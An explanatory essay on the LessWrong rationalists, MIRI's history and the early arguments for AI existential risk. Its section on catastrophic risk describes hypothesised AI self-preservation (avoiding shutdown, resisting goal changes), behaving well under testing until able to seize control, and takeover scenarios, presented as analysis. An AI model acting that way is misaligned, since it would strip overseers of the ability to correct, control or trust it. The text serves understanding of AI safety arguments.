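# The LessWrong rationalists, the origins of AI safety, and the building of AI

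## The people, organisations and ideas involved

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded it in 2009 with essays he had written for an older group blog, Overcoming Bias. The people who gathered around these two blogs, and later a third, Slate Star Codex, call themselves rationalists. They have no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Many of them believe that AI far more capable than people could end human life. Much of the organised effort to prevent such harm, known as AI safety, developed among them.

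Several of the first people to organise against the dangers of AI also wanted the technology, and some helped to build it. Yudkowsky's first organisation, the Singularity Institute, set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it campaigns for an international halt. In the strategy statement that explains this campaign, MIRI (2024) also says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed such AI. The chief executives of the three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a public statement in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and their companies went on building more capable systems. Rationalist ideas, donors and acquaintances had a part in founding those companies.

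### Rationalists, effective altruists and transhumanists

The team that runs LessWrong uses "rationality" to mean thinking that tends to produce accurate beliefs and, through them, decisions that serve the thinker's goals. Much of the community's vocabulary comes from research on cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) and from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how far new evidence should shift a belief. The core text is the Sequences, a long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009.

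None of this requires an interest in AI. The LessWrong team gives several reasons why the site covers it anyway: the study of AI overlaps with the study of how minds work, an AI researcher wrote the founding essays, and many members who wanted to improve the world as much as possible decided years ago that AI would matter enormously. The team adds that it maintains the site mainly to make powerful AI turn out well. Readers' views vary much more. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in 2025, 43% of the audience of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 35% were not very worried or not at all worried, and the rest were neutral. Many readers of a popular blog would never call themselves rationalists, so these figures describe the outer edge of the community better than its centre.

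Effective altruism is a separate movement, which took its name in 2011. Its members use evidence and argument to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape it. Effective altruists start from a moral aim, whereas rationalists start from a theory of good thinking, and they divide their efforts among global health, farmed animals and threats to human survival. The two groups share many members. In LessWrong's 2023 user survey, 28% of those who answered the question said they were effective altruists, 35% chose "sorta", and 37% said no. But the groups' priorities differ: according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a 2024 report, people active in effective altruism generally considered AI risk less promising than some other causes.

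The movement matters to this history partly because of its money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, became a large funder of AI safety. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while recording "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

Transhumanism is older than either. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits, and some of them looked forward to a "Singularity", the supposed point when smarter-than-human minds begin to drive progress. A person can hold these views without caring about cognitive bias or charity, but the rationalists inherited a good part of their agenda from transhumanist circles. The first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, was posted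 in February 2000, more than six years before Overcoming Bias began.

### The main figures and organisations

Yudkowsky was writing about the Singularity by 1996 and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Besides the Sequences, he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that brought many readers to LessWrong.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky were its main authors. Hanson is also one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics on AI. In late 2008 the two debated at length whether a single AI system might improve itself so abruptly that it overtook everyone else.

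Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and appeared on an early list of Overcoming Bias contributors. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* took the case for AI risk to a much wider public. Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist, began writing regularly on LessWrong soon after it opened, according to a history on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013, and much of the community's attention moved there.

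MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. By its own account, it turned to the safety problem around 2003, then spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities, including the rationalists, that might take such problems seriously. It then moved on to technical research. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first, because it has largely lost hope that the research will succeed in time.

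The AI developer OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, began in 2010 as DeepMind, an independent London company that Google bought in 2014.

### The argument for catastrophic risk

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend; early writings used the phrase "Friendly AI". An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value, so a world where people survived but could never again decide their own future might count.

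The argument starts from the power that intelligence confers. In *The Problem*, a summary of its case, MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. It points to the board game Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year, and to hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. As a minimum picture of superintelligence, MIRI proposes a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They could do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week, but they could not produce two hundred years of technology in that time, because experiments and construction take time however fast anyone thinks. MIRI concedes this and replies that fast thinkers would work as designers of space probes do, planning with great care, relying on simulation and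 running few real tests. The strength of that reply depends on how much of science consists of thinking, and people who doubt the whole argument often disagree with it at this point.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be supremely skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paper argues against the view, held by the Singularity Institute's founders in 2000, that a very intelligent being would also be wise and kind.

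One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and so come to want it. Bostrom answers that even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not show that the AI systems companies build will have bad goals.

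MIRI's argument starts with how developers build AI systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write goals into the system, and they cannot reliably tell from the trained network what it is pursuing. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced humans who love sugar and fat. Those tastes once went with good nutrition but now draw people to junk food. Training might likewise produce a system that pursues something that merely accompanied good scores. Specialists therefore distinguish *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal, from *inner alignment*, getting a system to adopt any chosen goal at all. The comparison with evolution is suggestive rather than conclusive, and MIRI grants that machine learning finds solutions much less randomly than natural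 selection does.

Bostrom argues that even a goal as dull as counting sand could make a superintelligence dangerous, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. He calls this instrumental convergence and credits the idea to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. A system can do more for its goal if it keeps running, so it has reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It also has reason to prevent changes to its goal, since a later version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Money, energy and computing power are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might alter its own goals so that others could trust its promises. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces without malice, because doing so helps it win, and people could lose their land, sunlight or lives to a superintelligence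 for the same sort of reason.

All of this assumes a system that persistently pursues long-term goals, which a program that only answers questions might not do. MIRI argues that useful systems will be persistent, because finishing a long project requires repeatedly finding ways around unexpected obstacles. Companies are trying to build systems that can do this.

A mistake in a superintelligence's goals might also be impossible to correct. Engineers usually learn from failures, and AI developers already fix their models by trial and error, but this works only while people can still change the system. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist changes and the ability to succeed. Testing beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a system that would seize control if it could has good reason to behave well until it can. Developers would then need to get alignment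 right on the first attempt that mattered.

The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this line of reasoning as the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and stress that it holds only under certain assumptions. Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, state these assumptions as three premises: superhuman systems will have goals, those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction, and the systems will probably achieve them. They judge each premise substantially probable and the conclusion therefore too probable to ignore, without claiming to know how probable. The chance that all three premises are true depends heavily on the probability given to each. If each has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the combined chance is about 22%. At 95% each, it is about 86%.

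This may help to explain why people who accept the outline still disagree so widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion said that he personally thought the risk was above half. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 nations. It found no consensus on loss of control, meaning AI systems operating beyond anyone's control. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts call it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

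### Chronology, 1996 to 2026

Accounts differ by a few weeks on when LessWrong began. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records a test version on 26 February 2009 and general posting from 5 March, which probably explains why the EA Forum dates the founding to early March.

- **1996:** Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
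- **About 2003:** The institute turns from hastening AI to making it safe.
- **2006:** Hanson starts Overcoming Bias.
- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how suddenly AI might surpass people.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky opens LessWrong.
- **2010:** The first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appears; DeepMind starts in London.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; Alexander starts Slate Star Codex.
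- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- **2017:** A rebuilt LessWrong opens for public testing after some years of decline.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** The heads of the three leading developers sign the statement on extinction; MIRI makes an international halt its main objective.
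- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears in February.

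## From hastening AI to fearing it, 1996 to 2004

Most of the people who first worried about Friendly AI had started as AI enthusiasts. In the 1990s many of them met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning transhumanist group. They discussed life extension, thinking machines and nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom. Their idea of a Singularity owed much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and named human extinction as one possible result. He thought such a mind would differ from a human one in more than speed, and suggested that a dog's mind could run very fast for a thousand years without reaching a human insight.

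Yudkowsky, then a teenager, took up the theme in 1996 in "Staring into the Singularity". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) still recommended that essay, or Vinge's books, to newcomers. He wanted them to grasp that the step from a human mind to one slightly beyond it would be as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

### A plan to reach the Singularity by 2010

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that he had published a strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). His message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave a target date of 2010, provided that work began soon. The strategy centred on a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. It would use each gain in intelligence to make the next redesign better, until it surpassed human ability.

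Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write, so he planned for volunteers to develop the core as open-source software, as others had done with Linux. He expected businesses to adopt it to save money. He wanted the first products to be modest tools that helped programmers find and fix errors. By his figures, information technology made up half of American capital spending, so a large cut in software costs could support a whole AI industry. That industry would supply ideas and computing power for the core research. The nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and, at the end, for the seed AI. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start.

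Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he feared nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology had at least an even chance of arriving by 2010, and he expected it to lead to wars that could destroy humanity. At the current rate of progress, he expected AI only around 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. Of the technologies that might rescue humanity, AI seemed the easiest to speed up with money and effort. Human extinction was therefore already central to his thinking in 2000, and he hoped to prevent it by speeding up AI.

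The Plan's simple method for such choices is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's illustration, one action gives a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another gives 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 1 and the war −w, the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3w and the second 0.45 − 0.2w, so the second is better whenever w is greater than 0.5. The answer depends on which futures are included in the sum. Yudkowsky defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity. This definition left out the possibility that the Singularity itself would be the disaster. He wrote that humanity was in no position to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

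He also wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or even China.

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon added a note to the Plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He had come to think, because of better ideas about seed AI, that a private research team might succeed without an industry around it, and the institute no longer intended to work in the open. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to move quickly because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

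### Why a superintelligence was supposed to be good

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some things are right and others wrong, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A more intelligent mind is better at finding out what is true, including what is right.
3. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
4. A superintelligence will therefore do what is right, and will understand it better than people can.
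5. People should therefore build one as soon as possible.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate version, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It was meant to work even for someone who doubted that anything is right or wrong. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility cannot favour one action over another. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and D the advantage of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected advantage of building one is p × D + (1 − p) × 0. This is positive whenever D is positive, however small p may be, so one can act as though life certainly has meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to discover that meaning, so he thought a superintelligence would have to do it.

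He argued that if the machine killed everybody, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

The arithmetic is correct, but the zero is not justified. People who think life has no cosmic meaning may still strongly prefer to stay alive, and the calculation leaves out that preference. Yudkowsky later located the deeper mistake in his idea of "should", which he had imagined as a force that would compel any mind that understood it. He had then unknowingly assumed that whatever could compel every possible mind must be what people mean by "right".

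The mistaken step is the claim that a mind that knows what is right will do it. A planning system predicts what each action would lead to and ranks those results. It picks the action a with the highest sum of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action and U(o) is the value the system gives that outcome. Putting a minus sign in front of every U would leave the predictions as accurate and the search for plans as thorough, but the system would work towards the opposite results. A chess program changed in this way would use the same skill to try to lose. A superintelligence could likewise know everything about human ethics and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Two equally able minds can therefore have opposite goals, as Bostrom later argued in his orthogonality thesis.

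### Friendly AI as a precaution

Yudkowsky abandoned the argument gradually. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he traces the change to a thought he had in 2000, that even if life were meaningless, some people would prefer an AI not to kill them. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. This bothered him because he had believed that nobody could have good grounds to fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and presumably wanted to live. He began to design a fallback morality in case a superintelligence failed to find one for itself. As he tells it, he was tidying up a theory and felt no alarm. But for the first time he had to ask how anyone would write a moral goal into a program.

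The institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001. Yudkowsky divided the work into three tasks: getting an AI to make a particular decision well, enabling it to learn what is right, and making it want to learn. He considered the last task unique to Friendly AI. Programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, and an AI that wanted to be good by human standards would help correct them.

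He told designers to plan for the worst, as bridge engineers do. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic and heavy lorries. Designers of a seed AI should assume that it might pass from human level to superintelligence within hours, that nobody could switch it off, and that the first version must contain no unrecoverable error. He called AI an existential risk and cited Bostrom, who had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly.

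The book is nevertheless optimistic. Yudkowsky's reply to readers who worried that an AI would serve its own goals was to ask where such goals would come from. He expected the safety work to take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, in which case a careful project would lose little time to a careless one.

He also rejected the main political alternatives. He thought legislators would choose rules that sounded safe, such as commands an AI could never override, and that no court could check whether a design was Friendly. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that computers would keep getting cheaper, which would put AI within reach of uncooperative states, then smaller groups, and finally a single hacker. Delay might even do harm, he argued, because more computing power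 makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. He thought the best policy was to choose the technology one preferred and accelerate it, which was why the institute had started its own Friendly AI project.

### The change of mind and the evidence for it

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates the decisive moment to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals, asked what they would have done, and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He had accepted by 2001 that an AI needed safeguards, but he had never felt that the project could fail. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people and still does not fasten the seat belt. Vanity had also played a part, since AI researchers lost standing with their peers if they admitted they were not ready to write code.

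Yudkowsky's new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. This broke with the method of the Plan, which was to compare the available options and take the best. He now held that even the best project in the world could kill everyone if its work fell short of the standard needed for success.

Yudkowsky wrote this recollection six years later, in essays meant to teach readers how to reason. He warns that memory is fallible and that he does not trust his reconstruction of the old arguments. Documents from the time support much of the story. The Plan and *Creating Friendly AI* show the early haste and the later optimism. In a December 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, he referred to his earlier mistake about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

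The same documents complicate the account of what Yudkowsky failed to see. In 2001 he wrote that everything depended on avoiding a fatal error, and he advised designers to assume that programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes. He had plainly stated that the project could fail, though only he can say whether he felt it.

The dates vary too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says he made his philosophical blunder at sixteen and admitted there was a problem when he was twenty, in about 2000. He says he then immediately asked what would happen if the programmers got it wrong. The 2008 essays describe a slower retreat. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says his 2001 self kept adjusting the plan and never said outright that he had been wrong. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby), an index to the essays, places the final realisation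 in 2003, and MIRI also dates its change of direction to "around 2003". The accounts are consistent if he recognised the problem in 2000 and gave up his old plan two or three years later. His memory is the only source for the single dramatic moment in late 2002.

### The goal the institute would give its AI

In 2004 Yudkowsky still meant to build a superintelligence. He hoped to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, and then start the machine before someone careless built one. But his view of the difficulty had changed completely. He now thought it would be easy to wipe out humanity, and he listed several ways to do it by accident. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought the hardest task was to design a system that could keep a chosen goal while rewriting itself, without destroying everyone. Choosing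 the goal was easier, and for that he proposed what he called coherent extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky introduces the proposal with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The proposal applies the same idea to all of humanity. A superintelligence would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed.

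The AI would measure agreement by how strong and settled people's preferences were, as well as by how many people held them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. It would also need broader agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, since a prediction about wiser future people is a poor reason to impose on present ones. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

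Yudkowsky chose this roundabout goal because he distrusted short lists of moral principles. Human beings have hundreds of separate drives, and an AI that served only ten of them would sacrifice the rest, perhaps keeping people safe by taking away their liberty. He also thought that programmers deserved no more say than anyone else. To test the idea, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were honestly afraid of making a mistake, and asked what they would advise an American atheist to do if he were writing a superintelligence. They could hardly expect him to follow the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to consult what all of humanity would want on reflection. By the same reasoning, they should do so themselves. Opponents might therefore accept such a procedure, provided that each expects reflection to favour its own side.

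Yudkowsky raised several objections himself. The programmers would decide how to predict people's wishes, and that decision could shape everything afterwards. The result might also horrify people alive today. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it, but he worried about letting people of the past veto the future. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000. He left the matter open, and warned that he might drop the whole idea in 2005. By his own account, parts of the essay were out of date within two days. The choice of goal also wouldn't matter until someone knew how to put a goal into a machine and keep it there.

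### Whether the institute should have tried

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, objected to the strategy that year. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) quotes the message, in which Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as raising human intelligence once the technology existed.

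In the December 2025 post, Dai argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, and would have been bad even if alignment had proved easy. The institute would have built its own answers to disputed questions about the nature of morality into an enormously powerful machine. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so a properly cautious team would never switch the machine on, and the plan would achieve nothing. Switching it on anyway would mean gambling with everyone's life. Dai compares this to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, let a whole profession examine them, and discovered years later that an assumption was false. A small group working fast and in secret would have far weaker checks.

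Dai also objects that success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, and that most of humanity, had it known, would never have trusted them with it. Coherent extrapolated volition was partly a reply to this worry, because it would hand the important decisions back to humanity. But it could do so only after the team had built the machine, and if the machine worked. Dai also claims that the plan inspired rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

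One commenter under Dai's post replied that a list of faults proves little, since the case for the plan had always been that it was terrible but every alternative was worse. A large international project would also concentrate power, miss hidden flaws, and have to settle disputed philosophy. Dai had once favoured cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses to work on the problem. The commenter pointed out that most existing geniuses do not work on AI safety, so producing more would probably speed up dangerous AI as well. Publicity about the dangers, which Dai had recommended in 2004, may have done more to hasten AI than the institute's own attempt to build it.

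These are good arguments against Dai's particular alternatives. They are weaker against delay, because they depend on the assumption that nobody could have held AI back for long. Yudkowsky believed this in 2001, and MIRI had more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement until it turned to policy in 2023. The reply also relies on comparing bad options, and Yudkowsky's lesson from 2002 was that even the best option might be fatal.

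To get around this difficulty, another commenter proposed trying to solve the problem and building the machine only if the solution survived every check. Dai replied that thousands of researchers working in public for years or decades might be able to provide that kind of assurance, but that MIRI's plans had no place for them because it believed it needed speed and secrecy. When no solution came, much of MIRI's research staff turned to other work.

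Another reply is that building the AI was never MIRI's main plan. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He remembered them trying to make progress on alignment, create a public research field, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Dai had first written that MIRI planned an AI that would "take over the world", and softened the phrase after Habryka objected. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled staff discussing drastic actions that might end the danger, such as destroying the specialised chips that run AI systems. The staff believed this would require a powerful AI with a limited task. Habryka answered that advising whoever builds such a system is very different from planning to build it.

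The documents from the early years support Dai's account. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had launched a Friendly AI project, and the 2004 essay sets out his plans in case he succeeded. Dai also quotes a later remark that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. After rereading some of the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that people had seriously debated the plan at the time. He also thought that raising human intelligence now looked like a much better bet. Dai and Habryka still disagree about how long the plan lasted. Dai is mainly describing the period up to about 2013, and Habryka may have become familiar with MIRI only after that.

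## How a blog about reasoning turned readers into AI safety workers

Yudkowsky needed help to carry out his plans for Friendly AI, but in the early 2000s he struggled to interest other people in them. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he often complained on the SL4 mailing list that other members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, then largely stopped posting to do the research himself. When that went too slowly, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required until there was a community that could find and train new researchers.

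Yudkowsky gave much the same explanation in a 2011 interview. He said AI research could not compete for support with a charity for sick kittens unless people understood why the more appealing choice might be the wrong one. They needed some psychology and decision theory to see this, so he had gone back to explain the basics. He added that the Singularity Institute had grown faster since he began doing so.

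### A blog with an open agenda

Overcoming Bias gave Yudkowsky a regular audience. LessWrong let other members publish too, and once it opened, Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some of LessWrong's first members came from SL4 and already knew the argument about AI.

Even so, LessWrong opened with a temporary ban on discussing the Singularity, which Yudkowsky announced on 9 February 2009, shortly before the launch. According to *Seq Rerun And Say No More Of It*, a community summary of his post, he thought Overcoming Bias had recently given too much space to the Singularity and too little to rationality, so he imposed a two-month pause. Members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* also lists artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a forbidden subject. It gives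 the end date as 30 April, which fits if the two months ran from the site's opening.

The ban was brief and public, and Yudkowsky was open about what he hoped to gain from the site. In a post that spring, "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" (now hosted in slightly updated form on Read the Sequences), he called it "a not-so-hidden agenda of Less Wrong" that many causes benefit when people reason better, because following the arguments for them takes unusual care. His own institute was an extreme example. After years of slow progress, he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists".

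Yudkowsky did not expect all his readers to work on AI. If atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana both taught some general reasoning, he argued, each group would gain a few supporters from the other's effort. He therefore asked every cause, including his own, to stop insisting in public that it was the best one. He thought people kept their donations in separate mental accounts, so hearing about another good project might raise the total they gave, while hearing that one project beat all others mostly led them to argue. He recruited for AI safety openly but indirectly, wanting many people to learn his methods and expecting some of them to reach his conclusion.

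### From cognitive bias to AI

The essays build on one another, and Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Overcoming Bias* that newcomers read them in the order he wrote them. Many of the early ones describe experiments on faulty judgement. In one, researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. A reader who accepts the lesson has reason to distrust the feeling that human extinction is only somewhat worse than an ordinary disaster.

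Bayes' theorem is the method for weighing evidence. In Yudkowsky's standard example, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has a chance of about 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%, of having cancer. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to forecasts that sound absurd. Many true predictions about the present would have sounded absurd a century ago, so a claim's strangeness is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

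Yudkowsky's later essays discuss minds, and one of their main warnings is against imagining an AI as a person. He illustrates this with a mistake in biology. Some biologists once expected that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to breed less. The biologist Michael Wade tested this with flour beetles by repeatedly selecting the groups with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs and larvae. Both outcomes keep numbers down, and selection does not favour the gentler one. The biologists had overlooked cannibalism because they looked for a solution they would find acceptable themselves.

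The reader then imagines, in place of natural selection, an AI that searches for whatever action best achieves its goal. The AI may likewise find a solution that no decent person would consider, so asking "what would I do in its place?" is a poor way to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as an enormous space, with every human mind inside one tiny dot.

Like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this argument is about which minds are possible. Developers do not pick at random from the possible minds, and today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. To show that real systems would be dangerous, Yudkowsky also needed the premises that human values are complicated and easy to get wrong, and that an AI might become too powerful to correct.

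The essays also gave readers a motive. The Alignment Forum's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* summarises "Something to Protect" as saying that many people only start to grow as rationalists once they care about something more than rationality itself. The last of the original series, *The Craft and the Community*, ran in March and April 2009 and covered how to build groups that could practise and improve these skills together. Readers who finished the essays had therefore learned about a method of reasoning, a danger that seemed to require it, and a proposal to organise.

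### The debate over a sudden takeoff

Hanson doubted that one AI could become too powerful to correct before anyone could respond. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and their dispute was a main reason the blog covered the Singularity so much that winter. A later collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues also includes posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman, who became an influential researcher on AI risk.

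Yudkowsky argued that human brains differ little in design from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have vastly more power over the world, so a modest improvement in the right place can have enormous effects. Evolution never improved its own way of working, and scientists cannot redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite itself, like the seed AI of his early plans, would not have that limit. He thought a single project might overtake the rest of the world this way within weeks or even hours, which he called a hard takeoff, or "foom".

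Suppose an AI's ability, I, grows at the rate c × I^a, where c is a constant. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on a. If a = 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth soon becomes explosive. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, a is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky expected explosive growth, but nobody had built such an AI, and the evidence available in 2008 could not establish the value of a.

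Hanson based his answer on economic history. Growth had sped up greatly with farming and again with industry, but innovations spread through trade and copying, so no small group took over the world. He thought intelligence consisted of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which many people would discover and sell. Hanson thought computer copies of human brains might one day make the economy double in weeks or months, but he expected many people and firms to share in the growth. He also distrusted arguments built on new concepts that nobody had tested against a range of cases.

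In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero gave his view some support. The DeepMind program had become the world's strongest Go player by playing against itself, without learning from human games, which suggested that a fairly simple method could replace a great store of human knowledge. Language models have since supported parts of both his view and Hanson's. As Yudkowsky would have expected, applying a general method on a larger scale has produced a wide range of abilities. But the models draw on an enormous body of human writing and need huge amounts of computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, all of which fits Hanson's picture better. The brain copies that Hanson expected to matter most have not arrived. The years of progress under human direction do not refute Yudkowsky's central claim, which concerns an AI that can continue that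 progress without people.

Critics have used Yudkowsky's old forecasts to ask how far anyone should defer to him now. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does this, though its author later conceded that the post should have explained how its examples were chosen, so that readers could judge whether they were typical.

### Fiction, meetings and effective altruism

Some people came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* rather than the essays. In the story, an Oxford professor raises Harry, who then investigates magic by experiment. AI hardly figures in it, but readers who liked Harry could go on to LessWrong and learn his methods.

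In-person meetings began before LessWrong did. riceissa's list *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong* includes announcements of gatherings in San Jose, Menlo Park and Boston in October and November 2008. Yudkowsky thought isolation was an obstacle. He wrote in "Common Interest" that supporters of unusual causes were few and scattered, and that if they all saw themselves as rationalists, someone would be more likely to find ten of them in any given city.

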